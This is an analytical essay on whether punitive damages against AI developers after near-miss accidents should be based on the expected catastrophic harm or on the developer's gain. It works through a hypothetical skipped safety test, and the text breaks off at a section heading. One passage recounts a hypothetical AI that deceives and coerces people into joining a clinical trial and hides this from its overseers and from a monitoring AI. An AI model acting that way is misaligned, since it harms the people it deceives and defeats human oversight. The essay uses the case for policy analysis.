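# Basing punitive damages against AI developers on their gain instead of the expected harm

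## Punitive damages, disgorgement and catastrophic AI risk

In American law, a company that wrongfully injures someone usually owes the victim only the amount of the loss. Courts sometimes add punitive damages to punish the wrongdoer and deter others. Some legal scholars want courts to award them against companies that develop advanced AI, in cases where a developer skipped a safety measure and its system then caused a small accident that could have been a catastrophe. A court could base the award on the catastrophic harm that the developer risked or on the money it made by skipping the measure, and these amounts can differ greatly.

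### Compensation, punishment and disgorgement

Compensatory damages cover the victim's actual loss. In *Income-Dependent Punitive Damages* (2018), Perry and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko count the idea that damages should put victims back where they would have been without the wrong among the most basic principles of modern tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as careless injury). A driver who carelessly causes $20,000 of injuries owes $20,000, regardless of how much the trip was worth to him.

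English courts began to award punitive damages in the mid-eighteenth century, and the first reported American case, in 1784, concerned a poisoning. In *State Farm v. Campbell*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2003) said that compensation redresses a concrete loss, while punitive damages are meant for deterrence and retribution. Retribution depends on how blameworthy the conduct was, but the proposals for AI aim at deterrence, which depends on what the next wrongdoer expects to pay.

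Disgorgement is an order to give up the profit or saving obtained by a wrong, regardless of how much the victim lost. The amount is often the same as compensation would be. *Brief of Remedies and Restitution Scholars* (Laycock, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thief who takes $100 and so gains exactly what the owner lost. It also describes a 1940 case in which the film studio MGM had plagiarised a play. The playwrights could never have made the film themselves, and the lower courts did not try to work out whether they had lost any money, but the Supreme Court still upheld an award of 20% of the film's profits.

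The brief supported the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, in a dispute over whether the agency must prove that investors lost money before a court can order disgorgement. In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously held that it does not have to, as Cadigan, Shah and Skey (2026) report in *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*.

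Disgorgement in this traditional sense returns the wrongdoer to the position it would have held without the wrongdoing, rather than punishing it. A gain-based punitive award against an AI developer would also use the developer's gain as its measure, but it would still be punitive damages, and the developer would pay it on top of compensation.

### Negligence, recklessness and strict liability

A court must decide whether a developer is liable before it decides how much the developer owes. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires, whereas under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that negligence is the dominant rule and that courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your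 AI Breaks It?*, gives keeping a pet tiger as another example and argues that the law should treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

Recklessness lies between negligence and intentional wrongdoing. The usual definition is conscious disregard of a substantial risk of serious harm, but Rapp finds in *The Wreckage of Recklessness* that courts have never applied its key elements consistently. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, though gross negligence is enough in some jurisdictions.

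Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. He adds that a developer might well owe punitive damages if it knew of a highly significant risk that its model would malfunction and released the model anyway.

The best-known test for negligence comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke away from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew had mishandled her lines. She drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but nobody on board could tell them that she was leaking, because her attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier. Her owner sued, and the question was whether the attendant's absence was the owner's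 own fault. Judge Learned Hand, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), answered that the duty to take precautions depends on three quantities: the probability of the accident (P), the size of the loss if it happens (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Under Hand's formula, it is negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability). Hand put no numbers into the formula and concluded only that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the owner should have had somebody aboard during the working hours of daylight. The current Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, lists the same three considerations as the primary factors in deciding whether someone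 was negligent.

Economists state the idea slightly more generally. In Shavell's notation, an injurer spends x on care, and an accident then has probability p(x) and causes harm h. The socially best level of care, x\*, minimizes x + p(x)h. Strict liability leads the injurer to choose x\* because the injurer then bears the cost of both care and accidents. A negligence rule that sets the required care at x\* has the same effect, since an injurer that spends x\* escapes liability and has no reason to spend more.

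Negligence and strict liability do differ in their effect on the activity level, meaning how much of a risky activity someone carries on, as distinct from how carefully. Even careful conduct causes some accidents. Under negligence a careful injurer pays nothing for them, so it ignores them when deciding how often to engage in the activity and does too much of it. Under strict liability it pays for them and cuts back. A court applying strict liability needs to observe only the harm, whereas a court applying negligence must also work out x\*, which requires knowing something about how the chance of an accident changes with care.

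### Why the penalty attaches to a near miss

All of this assumes that the injurer can pay for the harm in full. Economists call an injurer's inability to do so the judgment-proof problem, and catastrophic AI risk is an extreme case of it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) explains that a catastrophe could end without payment because the award might bankrupt the developer, or because the harm might be so disruptive that no working legal system remained to enforce the award.

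Even with insurance, a developer could not pay for the worst AI catastrophes. In an article for the magazine Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that kills one million people. Compensation would exhaust the developer's assets and any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, the company would pay nothing more for further deaths and would have no financial reason to prevent them. This problem is more serious if, as Weil holds in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the expected harm from AI lies in such scenarios. People who think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely will reject that estimate and consider the problem smaller.

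If nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, a court that wants developers to take the risk into account must make them pay beforehand, while they are solvent and a court can still order payment. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages for near misses, which are accidents that cause compensable harm and happen in a way that suggests a catastrophe could have occurred instead. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on AI liability and the insurance industry, also recommends expanding punitive damages to address catastrophic, uninsurable risks.

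### Optimal and complete deterrence

The right size of the penalty depends partly on its purpose. Optimal deterrence means discouraging only conduct whose expected harm exceeds its benefit. Complete deterrence, which Perry and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko call absolute deterrence, means making the conduct never worth doing. In their example of optimal deterrence, an injurer causes a loss of $100, and courts hold only one such injurer in four liable. A total award of $400 ($100 divided by 0.25) makes the injurer expect to pay $100, the whole harm. An injurer who values the conduct at more than $100 will carry on, and under optimal deterrence it should.

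Suppose an injurer gains $500 from conduct that costs a victim $100, and society wants the conduct to stop altogether. Compensation of $100 would leave $400 of profit, so the court must add at least $400 in punitive damages. This approach makes sense where the gain deserves no weight, as when someone hits another person out of spite. It is less obviously right for a company whose gain comes partly from bringing a useful product to market sooner.

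### A running example

The following case is hypothetical. Its harm figures are based on an illustration by Weil, but the developer's gain and the chance of a near miss are invented.

A developer about to release a new AI system decides to skip a safety test. This saves $10 million in testing costs and lets the developer launch six weeks earlier, which adds $40 million in net profit. The total gain is $50 million.

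Skipping the test creates two risks that taking it would have removed. One is a 10% chance of a near miss that causes $10 million of compensable harm and ends in a successful lawsuit. That 10% is the probability of liability, meaning the chance, given the wrongful conduct, that an accident occurs, someone traces it to the developer, and the developer pays. The other is a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The example assumes nobody recovers anything from the developer after the catastrophe.

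| Outcome of skipping the test | Chance | Harm to others | Expected harm | Expected compensatory damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litigated near miss | 10% | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Catastrophe | 0.2% | $1 trillion | $2 billion | $0 |
| Total | | | $2.001 billion | $1 million |

Omitting the test is plainly negligent under the Hand formula. The burden of the test is $50 million if it includes the profit lost by launching later, and the expected harm the test would prevent is about forty times as much.

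Compensatory damages alone would not persuade the developer to run the test. Skipping it gains the developer $50 million and carries a 10% chance of a near miss and a lawsuit, in which case the developer would pay its victims $10 million. Its expected damages are therefore $1 million, so skipping the test leaves it $49 million better off on average. Even if it has to pay the victims, it keeps $40 million.

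The result depends partly on the assumption that nobody recovers anything after the catastrophe. Bankruptcy costs a company's owners money, and a 0.2% chance of losing $24.5 billion in assets is an expected loss of $49 million, just enough to cancel the advantage of skipping. A small developer has much less than that to lose. Google and Meta have far more, so for companies of their size the result holds only if the catastrophe is so severe that no court is left to take their assets.

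Plaintiffs have already accused a developer of cutting safety testing short to launch earlier. Ramakrishnan cites an August 2025 complaint alleging that OpenAI moved up the release of its GPT-4o model to beat a Google launch by one day, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. The suit is over a teenager's suicide, not catastrophic risk. But the alleged choice is of the same kind as the one in the example, because the developer saves a measurable amount of time by exposing other people to an uncertain danger.

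Suppose the near miss happens. The victims sue and prove their $10 million of harm, and the court decides to make the developer pay more than that so that the next developer runs the test. The developer gained $50 million by risking a catastrophe with an expected harm of $2 billion. Should the court base the additional amount on the developer's gain or on the expected harm?

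## The case for awards based on expected harm

A company that has to pay for all the harm it risks has a reason to take every precaution that is worth its cost. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, illustrates this with a firm whose operations carry a 1% risk of a toxic leak. A leak would do $6 million of damage, but the firm could reduce that to $5 million by altering its operations. The alteration lowers the expected damage from $60,000 to $50,000. If the firm always pays for its leaks, it saves that $10,000 itself, so it will make the alteration whenever it costs less than that, which is also when society would want it made.

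When awards are based on expected harm, the court doesn't need to know whether a safety alteration exists, what it costs or how well it works. Shavell points out that a negligence rule works poorly for conduct that courts would struggle to include in a standard of care, such as research and development. An injured person can hardly prove that a company should have invented a safety technique that nobody has invented, but a company that expects to pay for the injury has a reason to look for one.

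Weil thinks this matters especially for AI, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe and so no regulator could write a sufficient list of rules. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he argues that liability leaves the search for precautions to the labs, which have most of the expertise. If a lab thinks releasing a system carries a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, he wants it to wait six months for researchers to develop better tools for seeing how the system works.

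Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underrates negligence law. Courts can already find a company negligent for selling a product too dangerous to sell at all, and a jury is unlikely to sympathise with a developer that released a model whose dangerous behaviour it could neither predict nor prevent. This argument works well for decisions about releasing a model but less well for research, since a jury that recognises a careless release may still not know how much the developer should have spent on inventing new safeguards.

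### Raising damages when liability is uncertain

Companies do not always pay for the harm they cause. As in the earlier example of the $100 loss, a court can restore the incentive to take care by dividing the harm by the probability of liability. Craswell calls this the multiplier principle and traces it to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, use it to argue that deterrence ordinarily calls for punitive damages only when an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability for the harm it caused.

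This formula fails for an uninsurable catastrophe, meaning one too large for any developer or insurer to pay for. If nobody can ever collect, the probability of liability is zero, and increasing an award that will never be paid does not deter the developer. The proposal is therefore to charge the developer for the risk after a near miss instead.

Craswell also warns that the multiplier is almost never strictly necessary. If the law says clearly what a company must do, and courts apply it without error, any penalty works if it makes breaking the rule more expensive than obeying it. A much larger penalty does no harm, because a company can avoid it by complying. The exact amount matters when companies cannot be sure of avoiding liability, because every increase then pushes them to take more care. So the case for matching the award to the expected harm is weaker for an obvious omission, such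 as the skipped test in the running example, than for precautions that no rule or court has specified.

### Weil's near-miss proposal

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from the humans in charge and from a less capable AI system that is supposed to monitor it. The drug makes 100 participants very ill, causing $100,000 of harm to each, or $10 million in total.

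The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion in harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Weil would have the developers and deployers pay $2 billion in punitive damages. Each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

The near miss justifies such an award because it showed that the system was willing to deceive people to achieve its goals. This came to light in a clinical trial, but if the system had had more ambitious goals or understood its situation better, it might have hidden its intentions until it could do far more damage. Weil argues that the people who deployed it probably could not have been confident that it would fail in the milder way.

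Existing law offers little support for this calculation. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his law review article, that no precedent bases punitive damages on harm that never occurred. Courts have awarded punitive damages mostly where a defendant has done a great deal of harm and most victims are unlikely to win lawsuits. Weil would also drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and he thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes. The constitutional limits on large awards are a separate obstacle. He is still promoting the idea. Harvard College (2026) listed a talk by him on the framework in February, and Ramakrishnan cites a version of the article due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027.

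Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive damages S for one plaintiff are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm from the defendant's conduct, so the first fraction is the plaintiff's share of that harm. The second fraction adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, EP, the elasticity, is 1. If they would reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms. The trial participants all suffered the same kind of injury, so the second fraction is 1, and each receives $2 billion × ($100,000 / $10 million),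 or $20 million.

### Dividing by the chance of a near miss

A $2 billion punitive award makes the developer's expected payment equal the $2 billion risk only if the near miss was certain to happen and to end in payment. In the running example, the chance of both is 10%, so to reach that amount the court must award $2 billion divided by 10%, or $20 billion, in punitive damages. Adding the expected compensation of $1 million brings the developer's expected payment to $2.001 billion, which is the total expected harm.

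A $2 billion award would still deter the developer from skipping the test, because its expected payment would be about $200 million, four times the $50 million it gains. But the award would cover only a tenth of the catastrophic risk. A developer that stood to gain $500 million would skip the test even though the expected harm was four times its gain.

Weil's account is ambiguous about this division. He defines CT as the total *expected* compensable harm, which in the running example is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. The formula then gives a total punitive award of $20 billion. But he also says that estimating CT really means working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done, because the developer will presumably withdraw it after it fails. That figure is $10 million, which gives an award of $2 billion. His clinical trial example does not mention the chance of a near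 miss. He says he wants companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, and when a near miss is uncertain, only the version with the division achieves this.

The difference affects which precautions developers take. Suppose no test could remove the 0.2% risk, but the developer's engineers could halve it by building a $300 million monitoring tool, which would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. If juries divide by the 10% chance, the tool cuts the award from $20 billion to $10 billion and saves the developer $1 billion in expected payments, so the developer builds it. If juries don't divide, the tool cuts the award from $2 billion to $1 billion and saves only $100 million in expected payments, so the developer doesn't build it.

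This example also shows a drawback of imposing the charge after a near miss instead of after actual harm. The AI developer benefits from its monitoring tool only if it can persuade a jury that the tool made a catastrophe less likely, whereas Craswell's firm benefits from its alteration automatically because the leak does less damage.

Developers also have to be able to pay. Weil told AXRP that, as he understands it, current insurance policies cover at most around $10 billion. If a developer could pay only $10 billion in total, its expected payment would be at most $1 billion, which is half of the catastrophic risk but still twenty times the gain from skipping the test. Weil wants legislatures to require liability insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities. But Shavell notes that American law sometimes forbids insurance against punitive damages, so a legislature would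 have to lift any such ban before the required insurance could cover these awards.

Ramakrishnan describes a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in one of two ways. One has a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the other is more profitable but has a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable release. He argues that negligence works better here because a developer that takes more care might escape liability. Punitive awards for near misses would also favour the safer release if they were based on expected harm, which is $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the riskier one. But that advantage shrinks once the larger award exceeds what the developer can pay, and disappears if it can't pay the smaller one either.

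### Estimating a catastrophe that did not happen

The most serious practical objection is that a court must estimate the expected harm from a catastrophe that never happened. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts to improvise these estimates, which would vary widely and leave out much of the available information. He thinks the resulting awards would send developers such a noisy signal that they might rather invest in good lawyers than in safety. He also doubts that courts will easily find small accidents that are reliable signs of a catastrophic risk.

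The size of the award depends heavily on the estimated chance of catastrophe. Suppose that in the running example the plaintiffs' expert estimates it at 0.2%, which leads to an award of $20 billion, and the developer's expert estimates it at 0.002%, which leads to an award of $200 million. With the smaller award, the developer would expect to pay about $21 million, including compensation. That is less than its $50 million gain, so it would skip the test. Still, in this example the jury could estimate the risk at about one-fortieth of its true level and the award would cancel the gain.

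Weil agrees that the estimate is hard to make, but replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on one. A regulator that orders a safety measure has at least implicitly decided that the risk justifies the cost. Trout's own alternative also requires someone to estimate the chance of catastrophe. He proposes a mandatory government program in which developers pay a fee for each training run, based on the risk. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, and would reward informative answers. This might produce better estimates than a jury could, and the government could charge the fee without waiting for an accident.

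Weil's second reply is that a jury knows more than a regulator acting in advance, because it has seen a particular system fail in a particular way. His own formula limits this advantage, because N is the risk that a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer made its decision, using the information the developer had or should have had. Evaluators may use the accident to choose which routes to catastrophe to investigate, but in his view they should not raise their probabilities just because it happened. He told AXRP that the failure can still reveal something about what the developer should have known.

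For each route, Weil suggests estimating the chance that the system is capable of causing the catastrophe and the chance that it would do so if it were capable. If evaluators put these at 10% and 2%, for example, the chance of a catastrophe by that route is 0.2%. Adding up the expected harm from the routes they studied gives a lower bound for N, because they may have missed others.

Liability can discourage developers from looking for risks. Ramakrishnan points out that a company's own tests may become evidence that it knew about a danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. Because Weil's definition includes the phrase "should have had," a developer could not reduce N by deliberately skipping a test that a reasonable developer would have run. The plaintiffs would still have to prove what that test would have found.

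Weil also argues that juries do not have to be accurate in each case. Only the payment that developers expect matters, so random errors cancel out as long as juries are not biased in one direction. This is less true when an award could exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose the correct award is $20 billion, but half of juries would award $5 billion and half would award $35 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer that could pay only $20 billion would pay either $5 billion or $20 billion, an average of $12.5 billion.

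### Catastrophes without warning

Weil says his proposal works badly if near misses are unlikely. If the chance of a litigated near miss in the running example were 0.1% instead of 10%, the award would have to be $2 trillion. A developer that could pay only $10 billion would then expect to pay at most $10 million, and would skip the test. If a system were certain to give no warning before a catastrophe, the developer would never pay.

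Developers might also prevent the small accidents without doing much about the large one. If a developer halved the chance of a near miss to 5% but left the catastrophic risk unchanged, its expected payment under an undivided award of $2 billion would also halve. If juries divided the award by the new chance, it would rise to $40 billion and the expected payment would stay the same. Even this correction fails if the developer eliminates near misses altogether. Weil wants juries to give heavy weight to the elasticity in his formula, so that the largest awards follow accidents whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk.

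He sees no strong reason to expect either problem, though he doesn't estimate how often a catastrophe would follow a near miss. Compulsory insurance would help if a developer wrongly believed near misses were rare, because an insurer might know better and charge more. If the insurer also expected no near misses, and was right, it would have no reason to charge for them.

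## The case for awards based on the developer's gain

If a court only wants to make the next developer run the test, it needs far less than a $20 billion award. The developer in the running example skipped the test to gain $50 million, and a developer that cares about money will run it once skipping is no longer profitable. Two separate arguments support basing the award on the gain. The first is that some conduct is worth nothing to society, so the law should make it unprofitable instead of charging for the harm. The second, which also covers ordinary carelessness, is that the award should be the smallest one that makes taking care the cheaper choice.

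### Charging for harm and forbidding it

Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, points out that the law can treat a harmful act in two ways. It can allow the act and charge for the harm, as when a company may create a nuisance as long as it compensates the neighbours. This approach calls for optimal deterrence and an award based on the harm. The law can also forbid the act and punish anyone who does it on purpose, as with fraud, which calls for complete deterrence and an award based on the gain. If wrongdoers always have to pay, an award equal to the gain leaves them indifferent between obeying and disobeying, so enforcing a prohibition requires an award slightly larger than the gain.

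Lord Devlin expressed the same idea in the English case *Rookes v. Barnard* (1964), which Perry and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko discuss. He said that courts may award punitive damages when they are needed "to teach a wrongdoer that tort does not pay."

One reason to forbid an act instead of charging for it is that the parties could have made a deal. If the law let people take Cooter's golf clubs and pay compensation, courts would have to work out what the clubs were worth to him. Because the law forbids it, anyone who wants the clubs has to buy them at a price he accepts. Sharkey (2012), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, treats this protection of property rights as one of the main alternatives to making injurers pay for harm. This reason has little relevance to catastrophic risk, since a developer cannot negotiate with everyone whom a catastrophe might kill. It applies better to Weil's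 clinical trial, since an honest company would have had to persuade or pay the participants.

The other reason to base awards on the developer's gain is that the conduct should not happen at all, even if the developer pays for the harm. In *Due Process and Punitive Damages*, Hylton (2007) imagines a company that gains $1,000 from each transaction but may injure the other party, causing a loss of $100. By spending $20 on care, the company can cut the chance of an injury from 75% to 25%. If courts award $100 per injury, the company will take care, because the $20 saves it $50 in expected damages. If courts award $4,000 per injury, even a careful company would expect to pay $1,000 per transaction, its entire gain, and would give up a useful business.

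Hylton would therefore keep the $100 award for ordinary injuries and award $1,000 or more for malicious ones. The larger award removes all the profit from deliberate harm and doesn't hurt honest companies, because they can avoid it.

In an AI case, then, a court has to be careful about which gain it takes away. Suppose the new system in the running example earns $2 billion over its lifetime, but only $50 million of that comes from skipping the test. An award designed to remove the whole $2 billion would go well beyond what is needed to make skipping the test unprofitable. It could also discourage careful developers from releasing useful systems at all if courts sometimes blamed them by mistake.

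### Worthless omissions and ordinary trade-offs

Few decisions about AI safety resemble malice, so the argument needs a way to tell which omissions the law should stop altogether. Hylton and Miceli (2002), in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?*, offer a test in a footnote. If care costs every potential injurer less than the harm it would prevent, nobody should omit it, and there is no economic reason to prefer a penalty equal to the harm over a much larger or even infinite one. They take this reasoning from Gary Becker's work on crime, and Hylton had applied it to lawsuits in 1998. But if care costs some injurers more than the harm it prevents, an oversized penalty leads them to take precautions that are not worth the expense.

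Falsifying the results of a safety test is an easy case under this rule. Reporting the true results costs almost nothing, and the developer gains from lying only by deceiving customers and regulators. Hiding a known dangerous behaviour is similar, as is switching off a monitoring tool because its records might be embarrassing in court.

Skipping a test is harder to classify, because part of the gain comes from launching a useful product sooner. But complete deterrence can make sense even when the gain has some value. In the running example, skipping the test would be worthwhile only if running it cost more than $2 billion. If every developer facing this choice would gain less than that by skipping the test, optimal and complete deterrence both require all of them to run it.

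Most decisions about testing are closer than this. A developer can always test for another week, but each week is likely to reveal less than the one before. At some point another week costs more than the harm it prevents, and that point comes sooner for some developers because delay is more expensive for them and their customers. If courts took away the gain from skipping any test that a developer could have run, developers would test for too long, so complete deterrence is the wrong aim for these decisions.

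Some failures are unintentional. A driver who misses a stop sign isn't trying to gain anything by it, and Cooter compares him to a soft-drink bottler whose quality control lets through a defective bottle. Compensatory damages give both a reason to be vigilant, and Cooter thinks anything more would make them spend too much on vigilance. An engineer who forgets to turn on a monitoring tool is much like the driver. But Cooter's conclusion depends on compensation covering the harm, and it would not if the tool was there to prevent an uninsurable catastrophe. The developer would then have too little reason to guard against forgetfulness. A gain-based award could take away what the developer saved by not checking its engineers' work, though that amount would be hard to identify.

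People disagree about whether any gain should be disregarded. Perry and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko note that Becker gave weight even to criminals' gains. They also quote the Supreme Court's nearly opposite position from 2001, that citizens may want to deter morally offensive conduct even if its benefits exceed its costs. Someone who believes that no company may gamble with a million lives for profit could cite that statement to demand complete deterrence of omissions that pass the Hand formula. The economic case for removing the gain does not depend on this moral argument.

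### Why an award equal to the gain is too small

The simplest gain-based remedy is a gain-only award, meaning punitive damages equal to the gain. It would be nearly enough to deter wrongdoing if every wrongdoer had to pay. But a wrongdoer that pays only some of the time keeps its gain the rest of the time.

In *Remedies and Incentives in Private and Public Law*, Levmore and Stuntz give the example of an injurer who saves 50 by omitting a precaution. There is a 50% chance that ten people will each lose 10, a 25% chance that five people will each lose 4, and a 25% chance that nobody will be hurt.

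| Outcome of omitting the precaution | Chance | Total harm | Payment if damages equal the harm | Payment if damages equal the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people lose 10 each | 50% | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Five people lose 4 each | 25% | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Nobody is hurt | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected amount | | 55 | 55 | 37.50 |

The precaution costs 50 and prevents 55 of expected harm, so the injurer should take it. If damages equal the harm, it will, because it would otherwise expect to pay 55. If damages equal the gain, the injurer pays 50 only when a victim appears, which happens three times out of four. It therefore expects to pay 37.50 and comes out 12.50 ahead by being careless. To correct this, the court has to multiply the gain by 1.33 (1 divided by 0.75). The injurer then pays about 66.67 three times out of four, or 50 on average.

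A gain-only award does much worse in the running example, because the developer pays only one time in ten. The court would award $50 million in punitive damages and $10 million in compensation, so the developer's expected payment is 10% of $60 million, or $6 million. Skipping the test still leaves it $44 million better off on average, compared with $49 million if it paid only compensation.

### The smallest award that deters

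In *Disgorgement Damages for Accidents*, Cooter and Porat (2015) propose that damages for an accident should equal what the injurer gained by not taking a precaution, divided by the probability of being held liable. They present this as a departure from existing law.

The formula follows from the injurer's choice. Let B be the gain from omitting the precaution, q the probability of liability, and D the total award. If courts make no mistakes, an injurer that takes the precaution gives up B and pays nothing. An injurer that omits it keeps B and expects to pay q × D. So omitting the precaution is profitable whenever

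B > q × D

Carelessness stops being profitable when D reaches B / q. An earlier version of the paper, Cooter and Porat's *Disgorgement for Accidents* (2014), therefore describes B / q as the smallest liability that deters deficient care. The derivation assumes only that the court has correctly identified a precaution that the injurer should have taken, whereas the argument for complete deterrence requires the conduct to be worthless.

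In the running example, B is $50 million and q is 10%, so the scaled gain award is $500 million, of which $10 million is compensation and $490 million is punitive. The developer's expected payment is $50 million, the same as its gain, so it is indifferent between running the test and skipping it. Huang's *The Equipoise Effect* is about this kind of balance. To make the developer prefer running the test, a court would have to award more. For example, awarding the full $500 million on top of compensation would raise the expected payment to $51 million.

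A scaled gain award is always smaller than an award that makes the injurer expect to pay for all the harm it risks. Under the Hand formula, the injurer's gain from a negligent omission is less than the expected harm, and it remains less when both amounts are divided by the same probability. In the running example, the gain-based award totals $500 million and the harm-based award totals $20.01 billion.

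Cooter gives an example that shows this difference clearly, although he uses it to support a harm-based award. A victim loses $10,000, courts hold the injurer liable half the time, and obeying the law would have cost $6,000. With ordinary damages the injurer expects to pay $5,000, so it breaks the law and saves $1,000. Cooter would double the award to $20,000. But $6,000 divided by one half is $12,000, and any award above that would make the injurer obey. Cooter says elsewhere in the paper that a court should typically impose the minimum punishment needed to deter, and by that standard his award is $8,000 too high.

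Cooter and Porat go further and say that their award is smaller than compensation. This is true of an ordinary accident in which the victims can sue for the whole harm, but not of a near miss. In the running example, the scaled gain award is 50 times the victims' losses, because nearly all the harm that the test would have prevented would come from a catastrophe for which nobody could collect damages. The award in a near-miss case therefore has to be mostly punitive damages.

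### What the court has to know

A court needs to know the developer's gain and the probability of liability to calculate the award. Cooter and Porat distinguish three forms of their remedy that require different information but give injurers the same incentives, a result they call an equivalence theorem. The court can choose the form that suits its evidence.

In his earlier paper, Cooter proposes a closely related formula for losses that money cannot make good. His example is a child's accidental death. Suppose a community expects people to spend $100 on a precaution that lowers the chance of such a death by 0.0001. Dividing $100 by 0.0001 gives damages of $1 million. The jury needs to know only which precaution people expect and how much it reduces the risk. It does not have to decide what a child's life is worth to the parents, which Cooter thinks may be impossible. This is an advantage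 when the feared harm is a very large number of deaths.

Cooter's formula divides the gain by the *reduction* in the chance of liability from taking the precaution, while Cooter and Porat's divides it by the whole chance of liability. The better choice depends on whether careful injurers ever have to pay. Suppose the chance of a near miss is 25% without the safety test and 15% with it. If only developers that skipped the test had to pay, courts would divide the $50 million gain by 25% and award $200 million. If developers had to pay after every near miss, whether or not they had run the test, running it would lower their chance of paying by only ten percentage points, so courts would have to divide by 10% and award $500 million. In the running example, the test removes the near-miss risk completely, so both formulas use 10%.

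### What a smaller award might improve

Cooter and Porat claim several advantages for damages that are only just large enough to deter. One is that a court may find it easier to measure the gain than the harm. The price of a safety test is certainly easier to measure than the harm from a catastrophe, but the gain is not always easy to measure. Levmore and Stuntz, for example, ask how a court would work out what a doctor gained by allowing a particular injury.

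Smaller awards also limit the damage from judicial mistakes, which can make even careful companies too cautious. Suppose that courts would wrongly hold 1% of the developers that ran the test liable for skipping it. Under harm-based awards of $20.01 billion, a careful developer would expect to pay about $200 million and might not release the system. Under scaled gain awards of $500 million, it would expect to pay $5 million.

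But an award that is only just large enough leaves no room for error in the other direction. In the same example, running the test saves the developer $45 million by lowering its expected payment from $50 million to $5 million. Skipping the test gains it $50 million, so it skips the test. The award would have to rise to about $556 million ($50 million divided by 9%) for the saving to equal the gain. The developer may also misjudge its own chances. If it thinks the probability of liability is 5% when it is really 10%, it expects to pay $25 million under the scaled gain award and skips the test. Under a harm-based award, it would still expect to pay $1 billion. Cooter and Porat acknowledge that smaller damages can either reduce or worsen the effects of errors.

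They also argue that their remedy encourages useful activities. Because the damages are based on the gain from skipping a precaution, an injurer that took every precaution it should have pays nothing. It therefore cuts back its activity less than it would under strict liability. The lower liability is better for society when the activity benefits many people who do not pay for it, as discovering a new medicine with AI might.

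Basing awards on gain works less well when the activity remains very dangerous after the developer has taken every required precaution. Suppose that a release still carries a 0.01% chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe even if the developer runs the test. The expected harm is $100 million per release. A developer that earns $60 million from each release will carry on, because it skipped no precautions and so has no gain from skipping them for a court to take away. Anyone who agrees with Weil that frontier AI resembles keeping a tiger will therefore see this as a defect of the proposal, while people who expect large public benefits and a small remaining risk will see it as an advantage.

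Smaller damages also give victims more reason to protect themselves, since someone who expects full compensation has less to lose from an accident. This advantage mostly disappears for near misses, because the trial participants or other victims would receive full compensation anyway, and possibly a share of the punitive damages.

A developer can also pay a smaller award more easily. The $10 billion of insurance that Weil mentions would pay the scaled gain award 20 times over, but only half of the harm-based one. Even so, the two awards deter the same developers from skipping this test. A developer worth $1 billion would lose everything under the harm-based award, and a 10% chance of that is an expected loss of $100 million, twice its gain. A developer worth $300 million could not pay either award in full. It would expect to lose at most $30 million under either one, which is less than its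 gain, so it would skip the test.

The smaller award still has an advantage, which is that a solvent company survives it. Perry and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko observe that when punitive damages force a firm to cut back or close, employees who had no part in the wrong also suffer. Courts and legislatures may also be more willing to approve an award that does not destroy the defendant.

### Multipliers that differ between developers

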